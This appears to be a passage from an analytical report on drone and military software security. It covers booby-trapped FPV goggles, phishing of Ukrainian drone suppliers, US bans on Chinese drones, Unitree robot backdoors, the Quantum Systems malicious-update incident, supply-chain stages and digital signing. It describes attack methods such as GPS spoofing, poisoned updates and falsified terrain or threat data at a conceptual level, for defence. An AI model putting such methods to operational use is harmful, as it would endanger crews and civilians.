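The evidence for the booby-trapped goggles is better because both sides agree on the main point. On 7 February 2025, Russian Telegram channels warned that volunteers had unknowingly delivered Skyzone Cobra video goggles containing explosives. According to the NZ Herald, Igor Potapov, a spokesman for a company that supplies electronic warfare equipment to the Russian military, told the state news agency TASS that every set in one batch contained plastic explosive.

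The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims* cites a source in Ukrainian military intelligence who claimed on 20 February that the agency was behind the operation. The source said the agency bought a large batch of goggles and added the explosives, and that volunteers then donated the goggles to Russian drone units. The source was anonymous, but the account fits what Russian channels and Potapov had already said about the explosives and the donations.

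The number of casualties is much less certain. Early Russian accounts in TWZ's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* suggested that investigators had intervened before anyone switched the goggles on. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported a Russian Telegram channel's later claim that units had received about 80 sets and that explosions had injured at least eight pilots. Without medical records or named victims, neither account is reliable, since Russia had reason to hide injuries and Ukraine to exaggerate them.

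The two sides also disagree about how the goggles were detonated and what role the volunteers played. Potapov said the goggles were set to explode when someone turned them on, while Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence operation caused explosions in Russian FPV drone goggles* (2025) cites intelligence sources who said they were detonated remotely. Those sources also said the volunteers had cooperated with Ukraine, but Russian channels said the volunteers had been deceived. According to Militär Aktuell, investigators identified one alleged sender, who had flown from Moscow to Istanbul on 3 February.

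This supply-chain attack targeted people, and nothing suggests that the goggles gave Ukraine access to a drone's video or controls. A firmware check would not have found the explosives, but an X-ray or a look inside the case probably would have. The attackers exploited the donations that helped Russian units get equipment quickly. Soldiers accepted the goggles without knowing where they had come from.

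### GhostShell and Ukraine's drone suppliers

A group that researchers call GhostShell has targeted office computers in Ukraine's drone industry since at least February 2026. The group sends archives of fake documents that appear to come from Besomar, a Ukrainian maker of fixed-wing drones. While the recipient reads what looks like a drone manual, malware installs in the background, 24 Kanal reports.

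SOC Prime's *GhostShell (MB-0009)* (2026) describes malware that can photograph the screen and steal saved passwords and other data. The fake documents cover drone hardware, charging stations and purchasing, which suggests, according to Rankiteo's *Besomar*, that the targets include military units, technical staff and purchasing officers. Rankiteo's summary is automated and therefore a weak source, but the documents' topics make its suggestion reasonable.

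The evidence that this campaign exists is much better than the evidence for viruses in captured drones, because researchers examined the malware itself. They have not publicly shown whose computers it infected or what it stole. The group could have used Besomar's name without anyone breaking into the company, since it only needed documents that looked convincing. There is also no evidence that the malware reached a drone, its firmware or the computers that build updates.

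Stolen design files could still help an enemy find a drone's weaknesses, and a stolen password might let an intruder reach more sensitive computers. From there, an attacker could try to alter an update before it reached customers, as happened at Quantum Systems in October 2026. GhostShell has not publicly done this.

Russia is the obvious suspect, but researchers have not proved its involvement. They initially attributed a malware sample to another group, and attackers can easily fake clues such as the language of a document. The researchers gave more weight to evidence that is harder to copy, such as the group's digital certificates and encryption methods. This evidence can link several attacks to the same group, but it does not show which government, if any, employed the group.

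Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported similar attacks before. One phishing email included pictures of drones supposedly for sale, and the attackers used malware that stole browser passwords, according to The Record. Google has also described a group that it thinks may be linked to Russian intelligence and that has shown growing interest in manufacturers with drone ties. The Hacker News' *Google Ties Suspected Russian Actor to CANFAIL Malware Attacks on Ukrainian Orgs* (2026) reports that this group is less skilled and has fewer resources than other Russian groups, but uses large language models to research targets, write phishing emails and answer basic technical questions.

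### PalachPro's claim to turn drones around

A pro-Russian hacker who calls himself PalachPro told the Russian outlet aif.ru that hackers can take over Ukrainian drones and turn them back, potentially against Ukrainian targets. In the interview, which Mail.ru summarised, he also said that hackers land Ukrainian quadcopters in large numbers and intercept video from FPV drones. He offered no recordings, flight data or dates that anyone could check.

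He said hackers could exploit weaknesses in the drones' communications, plant malicious code in the software of captured ground stations, or feed a drone gradually changing GPS coordinates. The GPS method resembles the White Sands test. False coordinates that placed a drone beyond its target could make the autopilot turn around, but making it hit a chosen building would be much harder. The ground-station method would work only if the altered software somehow returned to Ukrainian use.

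PalachPro also cited Bayraktar drones that began circling over Kyiv after losing contact with their operators. Drones ordinarily circle when they lose their control link, so jamming or a technical fault could have caused this. In May 2023 Ukraine's air force said it had shot down one of its own Bayraktars near Kyiv after losing control of it, probably because of a malfunction. PalachPro's claim about FPV video is easier to believe, since cheap receivers can pick up analogue signals.

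PalachPro's larger claim remains unverified, but a recovered drone with its flight log could confirm it. In a spoofing attack, the log should show the GPS position drifting away from the movement measured by the drone's other sensors. In a true hijacking, it should show a command that the crew never sent, which is also the test for Iran's claims. Investigators would need the ground station's log for comparison, and proof that nobody had edited either log. Testimony from the crew who lost the drone would also help, especially if the time and place they gave matched a recording the hackers had made during the attack.

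## Chinese drones and components in the US military

The US Army flew DJI drones too, until August 2017. They were its most widely used off-the-shelf drones, and its engineers had approved DJI products for flight more than 300 times. In a memo on 2 August, the Army ordered all units to stop using them, delete DJI's apps, and remove the batteries and memory cards. The memo cited Army and Navy studies of weaknesses in the products but gave no details. DJI complained that the Army had not consulted it, and soon offered a mode that stops its flight app from exchanging data over the internet.

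### From an Army memo to a ban in law

In May 2018 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, suspended the Pentagon's purchase and use of all off-the-shelf commercial drones, whoever made them, until it had a plan for dealing with their security risks. Units could apply for exemptions.

Congress made the restriction on Chinese drones permanent in December 2019. Under section 848 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, the Pentagon may not buy or operate a drone made in China or by a company based there. The ban also covers drones made elsewhere if they contain Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras or camera mounts, or use Chinese ground control systems or operating software. The Pentagon may still fly Chinese drones for purposes such as testing and training, and the defence secretary can grant waivers. Congress later added Russia, Iran and North Korea to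 the ban.

The American Security Drone Act, which Congress passed in December 2023, applied similar limits to the whole federal government. According to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*, the purchasing rule that implements the act bars contractors from delivering drones made by companies on an official list of foreign entities, flying them while carrying out a federal contract, or spending federal money on them.

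### DJI's fight over the Pentagon's blacklist

In October 2022 the Pentagon put DJI on a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Companies on the list cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. DJI sued in October 2024, and a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against it in September 2025 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). An appeals court partly reversed that ruling on 14 August 2026.

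In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia examined two Pentagon findings about DJI. The first was that DJI knowingly received help from the Chinese government through that government's military planning system. The Pentagon relied on a Chinese planning agency's recognition of DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies and is shared by more than 1,600 centres. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any assistance through this status, but the court considered the Pentagon's inference reasonable.

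The second finding was that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. In the public version of its report, the Pentagon had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. Garcia ruled that the lower court should not have constructed a justification from other parts of the report. The case went back to the lower court, which may now read the classified version.

DJI welcomed the partial reversal but remains on the list, according to DroneLife (2026). A new edition of the list in June 2026 included further reasons, among them an alleged affiliation with the People's Armed Police, and the appeals court did not decide whether these were sufficient. The public reasons concern DJI's relations with the Chinese state and do not depend on flaws in its drones' software.

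### No new foreign models

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls the sale of drones because they contain radios, and new radio equipment generally needs its authorisation. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that, for security reasons, it may not authorise. In December 2024 Congress gave security agencies a year to examine the Chinese manufacturers DJI and Autel. If the agencies reached no decision, the FCC had to add both companies' equipment to the list. DJI repeatedly asked the agencies to begin the examination.

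On 21 December 2025, a group of agencies convened by the White House determined that all foreign-made drones and critical components posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC added them to its list the next day, along with the DJI and Autel equipment named in the 2024 act. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the determination didn't name either company. The ban also covers drones that American companies make abroad.

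The list applies to new models. Shops could keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners could keep flying them, according to guidance from the FCC (2025). What the armed forces may buy depends mainly on section 848 and the other defence laws, not on the list.

The Pentagon keeps an approved list, called Blue UAS, to help units find drones they can lawfully buy. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), Pentagon assessors check that each product complies with the defence laws and have specialists try to break into it. The Pentagon describes approved products as "validated as cyber secure". Such testing is more reassuring than the untested confidence GAO's auditors found in some weapons programmes, but it covers only the version of the software tested, and the manufacturer will keep changing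 the software.

In January 2026 the FCC exempted from its ban Blue UAS products and American-made products whose domestic components account for more than 65 per cent of their cost. In July it extended both exemptions to 1 January 2028, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). A foreign manufacturer can also obtain a "conditional approval" if the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security accepts its product and its plan to move production to the United States. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) reports that Dronus obtained one for a drone and its docking station.

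DJI sued the FCC in February 2026, arguing that the agency had banned a whole category of products without findings about individual ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting*, 2026). It had also asked the FCC to reconsider. The Pentagon opposed such requests from DJI and Autel in November (Cole, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*, 2026). A day later, Dreid reported another round of exemptions for other products (*FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*, 2026).

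### What the audits looked for

A backdoor is a hidden means of access that someone deliberately built into a device. An ordinary flaw may give an intruder the same access, but it is accidental. The two are hard to tell apart from the code alone, because a careful developer could make a backdoor look like a mistake.

Researchers have found many flaws in DJI's products. In 2023 the German team that decoded DJI's identification signal also described 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones. Some let an attacker working through the pilot's phone crash the drone in flight. DJI fixed the vulnerabilities.

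A drone can also send data to its manufacturer with no flaw or backdoor, because the designers intended it to. Three studies looked for this and were broadly favourable to DJI:

- In 2018 Kivu Consulting, which DJI had hired, examined its drones, its app and the data passing to its servers. It concluded that users could choose whether to share their photographs, videos and flight logs.
- In 2019 the Interior Department tested DJI's "Government Edition", a version with altered software for official users, and found no data leaving the system.
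- In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI models for PrecisionHawk, an American drone company. It found some security weaknesses but no evidence of data going to DJI or China.

In 2020, the security companies Synacktiv and GRIMM reverse-engineered DJI's Android app and found that it collected details that identified the phone and could install new code without going through Google's app store. DJI replied that this update function replaced hacked copies of the app with official ones, and that nobody had shown it had been misused. That may well be true, but whoever controlled DJI's update server could have used the same function to put hostile code on a pilot's phone.

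These findings are compatible. Recording a drone's traffic for a few weeks shows what that version sent during the test, whereas Synacktiv and GRIMM examined what the manufacturer would be able to do later. The Government Edition results are also weak evidence about the ordinary drones that soldiers had bought in shops.

A Pentagon summary that became public in 2021 reported no malicious code in two DJI Government Edition models and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon responded that the release was unauthorised and that it still considered DJI's products a potential threat.

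A manufacturer that distributes updates also has power over drones it has already sold. In August 2017 DJI announced that its small Spark drone would not take off after 1 September unless the owner had updated both the aircraft and its battery. The update was meant to stop the drone losing power in flight, but a hostile manufacturer could use the same power to ground an army's drones, which would count as denying on the five-level scale. With a more elaborate update, it might command them.

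There is no public evidence that anyone has remotely seized a US military drone through its manufacturer. The determination attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) warns that manufacturers could disable police drones or coordinate swarms of privately owned ones, but cites no case of either. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because American forces have flown few Chinese drones since 2018 and a government with such access would probably save it for a war.

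### Robot dogs with a way in

The evidence of remote access is much stronger for a four-legged robot made by Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China. Unitree sells its robots at prices that universities and hobbyists can afford. In 2023, US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from the back of a robot dog that observers identified as Unitree's Go1.

In March 2025 researchers disclosed that the Go1's firmware connected the robot to a remote-access service based in China. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that this connection allowed remote surveillance without authentication. Because the robot opened the connection itself, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not have stopped it. Go1 robots with this connection were later found on the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC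 adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*.

That survey calls the connection "backdoor-like", which is sensible because Unitree's engineers could have built it to help customers with faults and then failed to protect or disclose it. Whatever the motive, a stranger can get in without the owner knowing. There is no public evidence that anyone used the connection to reach the Marines' robot.

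Later models had a different weakness. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found that Unitree's Go2 protected its Bluetooth set-up with an encryption key built into the product, so dismantling one robot could expose the others. The survey describes a second fault in the same process, which let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of the robot's computer. This fault affected several Unitree models, including humanoids, and an infected robot might have passed the attack to others nearby.

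*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes similar carelessness in a Unitree humanoid. An AI program used in the assessment found that all the devices shared login credentials. One part of the software did not check the identity of the server it connected to, so an attacker between the robot and the server might have been able to alter commands. These flaws look serious but ordinary, and a buyer who looked only for deliberate backdoors would have missed them.

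On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list, citing the risk that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". The ban covers only new models and exempts sales to the federal government, according to Quartz (2026). Section 848 doesn't cover those exempted sales, because it concerns aircraft.

*FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the FCC allowed manufacturers to keep sending security updates until 2029 to robots it had already authorised. Known flaws would remain unpatched without these updates, so owners must keep accepting code from companies whose new products the government considers too dangerous to admit.

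### The parts inside an American drone

An American company can assemble a drone in the United States and still buy its radio, motors and batteries from China. Some of these parts contain small computers that run their own firmware.

| Part | Can it carry code? | What hostile code could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Yes, it runs the autopilot | Ignore the pilot or fly somewhere else |
| Radio | Yes | Block or delay messages, and read or forge them if the radio itself handles the keys |
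| Satellite-navigation receiver | Yes | Report a false position |
| Digital camera | Yes | Alter the picture or stop it |
| Motor | A plain motor can't, but the controller that sets its speed can | Stop the motor in flight |
| Battery | Plain cells can't, but a battery with a management chip can | Report a false charge or cut the power |

The FCC introduced a similar distinction in rules that took effect on 13 October 2026. They restrict "logic-bearing hardware", which Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) describes as digital parts whose timing signals run faster than 9,000 pulses a second. Even a very simple processor exceeds that. Wiring, resistors and plain battery cells don't count.

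The FCC's new rule applies only to parts from companies named on the Covered List, such as DJI. A speed controller from a little-known Shenzhen workshop may also contain code, but the FCC decided not to extend the rule to other manufacturers for now. The Pentagon's rules are stricter about flight controllers and radios, but the original section 848 did not name motors or batteries.

The 65 per cent test is also a poor guide to security, because it measures cost. A flight controller may account for a small share of a drone's price even though it controls the aircraft. A manufacturer could pass the test with an expensive American airframe and a cheap foreign processor. The manufacturer would still have to comply with section 848 to sell the drone to the Pentagon.

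Parts that contain no software can also create dependence. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had relied on a Chinese supplier for its batteries. Skydio had to ration them to one per drone. For a customer who needed to fly all day, this was worse than having one flight jammed, even though no one had tampered with the aircraft.

Brand names are also an unreliable guide to a drone's origin. *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) reports that the FCC suspects several companies of rebranding DJI products. The FCC has also begun proceedings to revoke two authorisations held by Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming to build its drone in the United States.

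### What the bans buy

The argument for the bans depends more on what China could make DJI do than on what DJI has done. According to the determination behind the FCC's ban, foreign laws may compel a manufacturer to hand over flight data or change a drone's behaviour through an update. An audit can't rule out a hostile update, because the update might not exist yet. Even a manufacturer that refused to send one could have to stop supplying spare parts in a war.

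Opponents reply that Americans are giving up better and cheaper drones because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. Garcia quotes testimony that DJI has 90 per cent of the world consumer drone market, which suggests that rivals have trouble matching its products. Digital Camera World's *Democrats trounce Trump; will it save DJI drones for Americans?* says the magazine has seen no evidence for the security claims and suspects that the government wants to help American companies such as Skydio.

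The FCC has also proposed to stop sales of existing foreign models with "military-grade" features, which include thermal cameras. Federal agencies would be exempt. The proposal drew more than 3,800 comments, and TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports that nearly all opposed it. The commenters are not a representative sample, though sheriffs and farmers who use these cameras know what they would lose.

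The case for banning Chinese drones is strongest for the armed forces. An army can keep its DJI drones off the internet and replace their firmware, as Russian and Ukrainian units do, but it still needs spare parts from a country it might have to fight. A county sheriff has much less reason to expect China to ground his drone, and loses more by paying extra for a replacement.

The FCC's ban on all foreign production is harder to defend on security grounds, since it treats a factory in an allied country like one in Shenzhen. The government's other stated reason is to build up American industry, and the FCC says more than $4 billion has gone to US drone and related companies since December 2025. A larger domestic industry may eventually reduce dependence on Chinese parts, but it won't remove ordinary flaws, and an intruder can still corrupt a trusted supplier's updates, as happened at Quantum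 Systems.

Tariffs are making parts more expensive. Since September 2026 the United States has charged an extra 100 per cent duty on large drones, drones with thermal cameras and some components. It is due to charge an extra 25 per cent on others from February 2027. Manufacturers can avoid the extra duties while they build an approved factory in the United States. Those that can't may have to raise their prices just as the Pentagon wants soldiers to treat small drones as expendable, like ammunition.

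## The Quantum Systems attack and the software supplied to military aircraft

Drone updates can be unsafe even when the manufacturer is domestic. In late October 2026, intruders used the German drone manufacturer Quantum Systems to get a malicious update onto servers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces.

Quantum Systems builds reconnaissance and interceptor drones in Gilching, near Munich. According to Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, a Romanian account of the Financial Times' report on the attack, investors valued the company at €7 billion in 2026. It has contracts with the German, Spanish and Dutch armed forces and more than 200 employees in Ukraine. Ukraine and Germany fly its Vector reconnaissance drone, which the Bundeswehr calls the Falke (falcon). Crews plan the Vector's flights with a program called QBase, and the intruders disguised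 their malware as a QBase update.

### What the company confirmed and what the press added

Quantum Systems published a statement on the evening of 12 November, which is quoted in The Insider's *Немецкий производитель дронов Quantum Systems подвергся хакерской атаке* (2026). The company said it had detected an incident in late October, an internal investigation had found an active attack by hostile actors, and its staff had contained the threat together with the authorities. It also said its drones were safe to operate. In the version quoted in CNA's *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again after cyberattack*, it based the safety claim partly on "the characteristics of the incident", without explaining what they were. The company didn't say what the attackers were after, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum*.

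The story of the false update comes from unnamed sources. One told the Financial Times that Quantum had informed its customers about a malicious file sent out through the QBase update server. According to TRT Haber's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* (2026), Der Spiegel, relying on security sources, reported that the intruders had entered the company's corporate network and placed the malware on an internal server. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that the malware spread from there to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, but did not reach any drones. The Financial Times and Der Spiegel seem to have had different sources and agree on the main point, so the account is probably right, though nobody has published a technical analysis of the malware.

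The reports differ on who noticed the update. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's summary of Der Spiegel, people checking the customers' servers found an update that nobody had planned. TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* reports that someone inside the company raised the alarm, and adds that it is unclear how many customers installed the file. Der Spiegel's version deserves more weight because it is closer to the original sources. If it is right, the company's own controls failed to stop the file from being sent, and a customer's check found it.

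The reports also differ on QBase, which Der Spiegel calls mission-planning software and the Financial Times calls a system for both planning and ground control. Malware in a program that only plans flights could give a drone a bad plan. If the program also controls the drone in flight, the malware might be able to command it. No public report describes what this malware was built to do.

The intruders failed to plant malware in the drones, as TechRadar's headline *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* indicates, but they did get their file onto military servers. That is further than the known attackers of Ukraine's drone suppliers are publicly reported to have got.

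The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution, which kept the company out of a recent military exercise, according to the Financial Times. Mackenzie, Wacket and Hübner (2026) reported in *Quantum Systems* that on 13 November the company said the drones were flying again and no other customer had grounded its drones, while the defence ministry referred questions back to the company. The grounding lasted about three weeks at most. The attack did not compromise an aircraft at any of the five levels, but the Bundeswehr still lost the use of its Quantum Systems drones for that time, much as Russian technicians stopped installing firmware after the attack on the "1001" servers. Other customers may have kept flying because the malware never reached them, or because grounding the fleet would have done them more harm. A Ukrainian unit that depends on the Vector to find Russian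 artillery can't wait for an investigation as easily as a German unit on exercise can.

Neither Quantum nor the investigators have publicly identified the intruders, according to TechRadar. Cybercrime prosecutors in Bamberg opened a case against unknown suspects, and Germany's domestic intelligence service, military counterintelligence service and federal cybersecurity agency joined the investigation.

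Suspicion falls on Russia because Quantum supplies Ukraine, and because German domestic intelligence had warned in July that Russia might attack such companies. Fromm, in *Ein Cyberangriff, der viele Fragen aufwirft*, quotes someone in the industry who said any answer about who was behind the attack would be speculation, but who did not think it was a coincidence that German arms companies were targets. He also reports that most attacks on German drone makers are small attempts at disruption, which makes this one unusual.

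TecnoAndroid links the attack to Germany's announcement in October that it would pay for Quantum interceptors built in Ukraine. The timing is weak evidence for that link. If the announcement prompted the attack, the intruders had about three weeks to enter the network, learn what a QBase update looked like and imitate one. That is possible, but Quantum had been supplying Ukraine for years, so they could also have started long before the announcement.

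### From the developer to the aircraft

An update passes through several hands before it affects a flight, and an intruder can interfere at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Programmers write the source code | Add hostile lines, or tamper with a public component that the programmers use |
| Build server | A computer turns the source code into a finished program | Add code that the programmers never see |
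| Signing | The company attaches a digital signature | Get a hostile file signed, or steal the key |
| Distribution | A server sends the update to customers | Swap the file or add another |
| Customer check | The customer inspects the update before allowing it onto other machines | Disguise the file well enough to pass |
| Planning computer | Crews prepare routes and maps and load them onto the drone | Change the mission data |
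| Aircraft | The onboard computer stores and uses what it receives | Change how the drone flies |

The reported attack on Quantum Systems reached the software distribution stage and then the customers' servers. The most important open technical question is whether the intruders also reached an earlier stage, because later checks generally rely on the earlier stages being sound.

The best-known attack on a build server came to light in 2020. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence, broke into the American software company SolarWinds and altered its network-management program while the build server was assembling it. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders went on to exploit only a small number of those customers' networks.

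A much less selective attack in 2017 used a false update to Ukrainian accounting software to infect computers in at least 65 countries, according to Rzeczpospolita's report on Quantum. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. Companies with no part in the war lost computers because they did business in Ukraine and used the program to pay their taxes. Malware in a drone maker's update could similarly reach customers the intruder had no interest in.

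Attackers can also interfere with distribution without entering the supplier's servers. CubePilot, an Australian company, makes autopilot hardware, some of which goes to Ukraine, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026). On 24 July 2026 an intruder took over the settings of the company's internet domain. These settings tell a visitor's computer which machine to contact, so the intruder could send visitors to a different machine. The intruder also obtained certificates for the company's web addresses, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). A customer's browser would then have shown a secure connection to the right address.

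CubePilot regained control the same day. It told customers not to install firmware they had downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks, and considered earlier downloads safe. There is no confirmation that anyone received altered firmware. The secure connection would not have helped a customer who did, because it protects a file only while it travels from whichever machine the customer has reached. A signature on the firmware itself would have protected customers better, unless the intruder had the signing key.

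### What a digital signature proves

Unlike MAVLink's message signing, which relies on one shared key, a digital signature on an update uses two. The supplier signs the update with a private key, which it keeps secret, and customers check the signature with a public key, which anyone may have. An enemy who captures a planning computer gets only the public key, which cannot be used to sign updates.

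The RSA method, one of the oldest, can show how this works with small numbers. Suppose the supplier publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. A public function reduces the whole update to a short number called a hash, say 4. The supplier raises 4 to the power of its secret number, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

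The signature is 16. The customer raises it to the power of the published number, 3:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

The customer also calculates the hash of the received file. If it is also 4, the signature is valid. If someone altered the file on the way and its hash is now 5, the numbers don't match and the customer's computer rejects the file. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret 7. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to get the private key from the public one with today's computers.

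A valid signature therefore proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, not that the file is harmless, approved by the company's managers, or the latest version. An intruder might send out an old update with a known weakness. Its signature would still be valid, so the customer's software would accept it unless programmed to reject older versions.

The customer also has to check who signed the software. In May 2026 attackers replaced some download links on the website of JDownloader, a German program for downloading files, so that visitors received malware. The developer is AppWork, but the fake installers listed publishers such as "Zipline LLC", according to Dr. Web's *JDownloader lieferte 24 Stunden lang Malware aus* (2026). A user noticed after Microsoft's security software raised a warning. A planning computer should not rely on users to notice. It can store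 the supplier's public key in advance and reject any software whose signature does not match it.

Some computers apply the same check to all the software they run at startup. With Secure Boot, a standard feature of modern PCs, each program checks the signature of the next before handing over control, and the computer stops if a check fails. A drone's onboard computer can work in a similar way. The manufacturer keeps the private key, as IT-Administrator's *Ablauf der Windows-Zertifikate für Secure Boot* explains, but some manufacturers have carelessly shipped machines with insecure test keys.

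All of this fails if the intruder controls the signing stage. He may steal the private key and sign files wherever he likes. A supplier can make theft very difficult by keeping the key inside a device that signs files but never reveals the key. But the device signs any file in its queue, so an intruder who can add a file there gets a genuine signature on it. The SolarWinds intruders didn't need to add a file, because they altered the program before it reached the queue.

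Suppliers can make this harder by requiring two people to approve each signature and by keeping the signing device off the network. They can also build the program from the same source code on two separate computers and compare the results. If the results differ, someone may have tampered with one of the computers. The comparison would not reveal hostile lines in the source code itself, since both builds would include them. A large customer can add its own signature after testing an update, so that its planning computers accept only files that both it and the supplier have signed.

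No public report says whether QBase checks signatures or whether the false update had a valid one. If it was unsigned or had the wrong signature, an automatic check should have rejected it, and the intruders may have reached only the distribution server. If the signature was valid, the intruders had got further into the company, and Quantum would have to replace its signing key and re-examine earlier updates. The fact that the update was unplanned is little evidence either way, because an unplanned file would be out of place whatever its signature. It does suggest that the defence that worked could have failed if the intruders had tampered with a planned release, because the people who checked the servers would have been expecting it.

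### False data in a sound aircraft

An attacker who reaches only the planning computer can still do damage, because the autopilot follows the plan it receives. Suppose a drone has to cross a ridge whose top is 500 metres above sea level, but a false map gives the height as 300 metres. The crew asks for 100 metres of clearance, so the planning program sets an altitude of 400 metres. The drone holds that altitude and hits the ridge 100 metres below the top. An investigator who checked the drone's flight software afterwards would find nothing wrong.

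A false threat file misleads the people who plan the mission. If it lists an air-defence missile's range as 15 kilometres instead of 40, a route that passes 25 kilometres from the missile looks safe. A false route can send the drone to photograph the wrong valley, or change where it flies after losing its link. These attacks reach the third level of compromise, "misleading". On a one-way attack drone, false target coordinates could do as much harm as a hijacking.

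Researchers described a related danger for a civil, crewed aircraft in August 2026. They built a coin-sized device that, when plugged into a maintenance port on the outside of a Boeing 737, could change the weight and temperature data shown to the pilots. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that wrong figures could lead to wrong take-off speeds. The device could also reprogram the autopilot. The researchers worked on a laboratory copy of the aircraft's electronics, and Hackaday considers the attack largely theoretical because it requires access to the parked aircraft.

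Crews can catch false data by comparing it with something the attacker has not touched, such as a map from another supplier or a sensor that measures the drone's height above the ground. They can also read the finished plan back from the drone before take-off. They should do that on a separate computer, because malware on the planning computer could display the correct route and load a different one onto the drone. Terrain data is easier to check than the position of a mobile missile launcher, because terrain rarely changes and the threat file may be the crew's only information about the launcher.

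### The F-35's ground software

The F-35 is a crewed fighter, so its pilot can notice and overrule some errors that a drone would follow. But the F-35 depends heavily on ground software, and American auditors and testers have published far more about that software than about any drone's.

The F-35's logistics system, ALIS, records the condition of parts, tells technicians what to repair, orders spares and helps to plan missions. In 2016 GAO found that data from the whole American fleet passed through a central entry point and a main computer, neither of which had a backup. A failure of either could have taken the entire fleet offline. The lack of a backup also hampered security tests. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the F-35 programme had held up planned tests on the working system in 2015 because it feared they would disrupt operations. In its report for fiscal 2018, DOT&E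 wrote that the programme had still not fixed some weaknesses found in earlier tests. It later recommended testing how squadrons would operate without ALIS for an extended period.

False data also caused problems in ALIS without any attacker. In March 2020 GAO reported that electronic records for parts were often wrong, damaged or missing, so ALIS marked aircraft as unfit to fly when technicians knew they were safe. Some commanders flew aircraft that ALIS had marked as unfit. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra work because of the system's faults.

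They were probably right to do so, but the habit is a security problem. If an intruder altered records to ground aircraft, the tampering would at first look like ordinary bad luck. Hiding a real fault would be harder, though people who had learned to distrust the system might dismiss a genuine warning about the fault.

In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that a new system, ODIN, would replace ALIS by the end of 2022. The Pentagon missed that date and switched to a gradual replacement, starting with smaller servers that ran the existing ALIS software. ODIN's designers intended it to receive updates much more often than ALIS. Frequent updates should fix known weaknesses sooner, but they also give the people who check them more to examine and less time for each.

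The F-35's mission-data files, which are separate from its flight software, describe the radars and other equipment the aircraft may encounter so that its computers can recognise them. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepares the files for US forces. DOT&E criticised the laboratory's tools for years as slow and inadequate.

Early in 2022, F-35s flying near Ukraine detected a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system but could not identify it, according to the American commander Craig Andrle. Intelligence officers knew what it was, but it was apparently transmitting in a way that nobody had recorded before. Specialists then used the new recordings to update the files that the aircraft use to identify such systems. Nobody had attacked the data, and the pilots had other information to rely on. However, an intruder might cause the same failure by deleting an entry from such a file,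 and a drone with no crew member to question the result would be more likely to fly on.

Countries that buy the F-35 worry about the supplier as well as intruders. In March 2025, when European politicians feared that Washington could disable their aircraft remotely, the Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no "kill switch". Even if that is true, buyers may still depend on the supplier. An air force that stopped receiving software, spare parts and mission data could fly for a while, but its aircraft would gradually fail to recognise newer radars and then run short of parts. Ukraine's dependence on Starshield was more immediate, because SpaceX's network could affect drones already in the air.

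### Reaper manuals for sale

Intruders sometimes take information about a drone without affecting any system that helps it fly. In June 2018 the security company Recorded Future found a hacker offering Reaper documents for $150 to $200 on a criminal forum. He had broken into the computer of a captain in a Reaper maintenance unit at Creech, through a home or office router that still had its factory password, and taken maintenance course books and a list of airmen assigned to the unit. The router's manufacturer had warned owners about this two years before, and the captain had recently completed a course on computer security.

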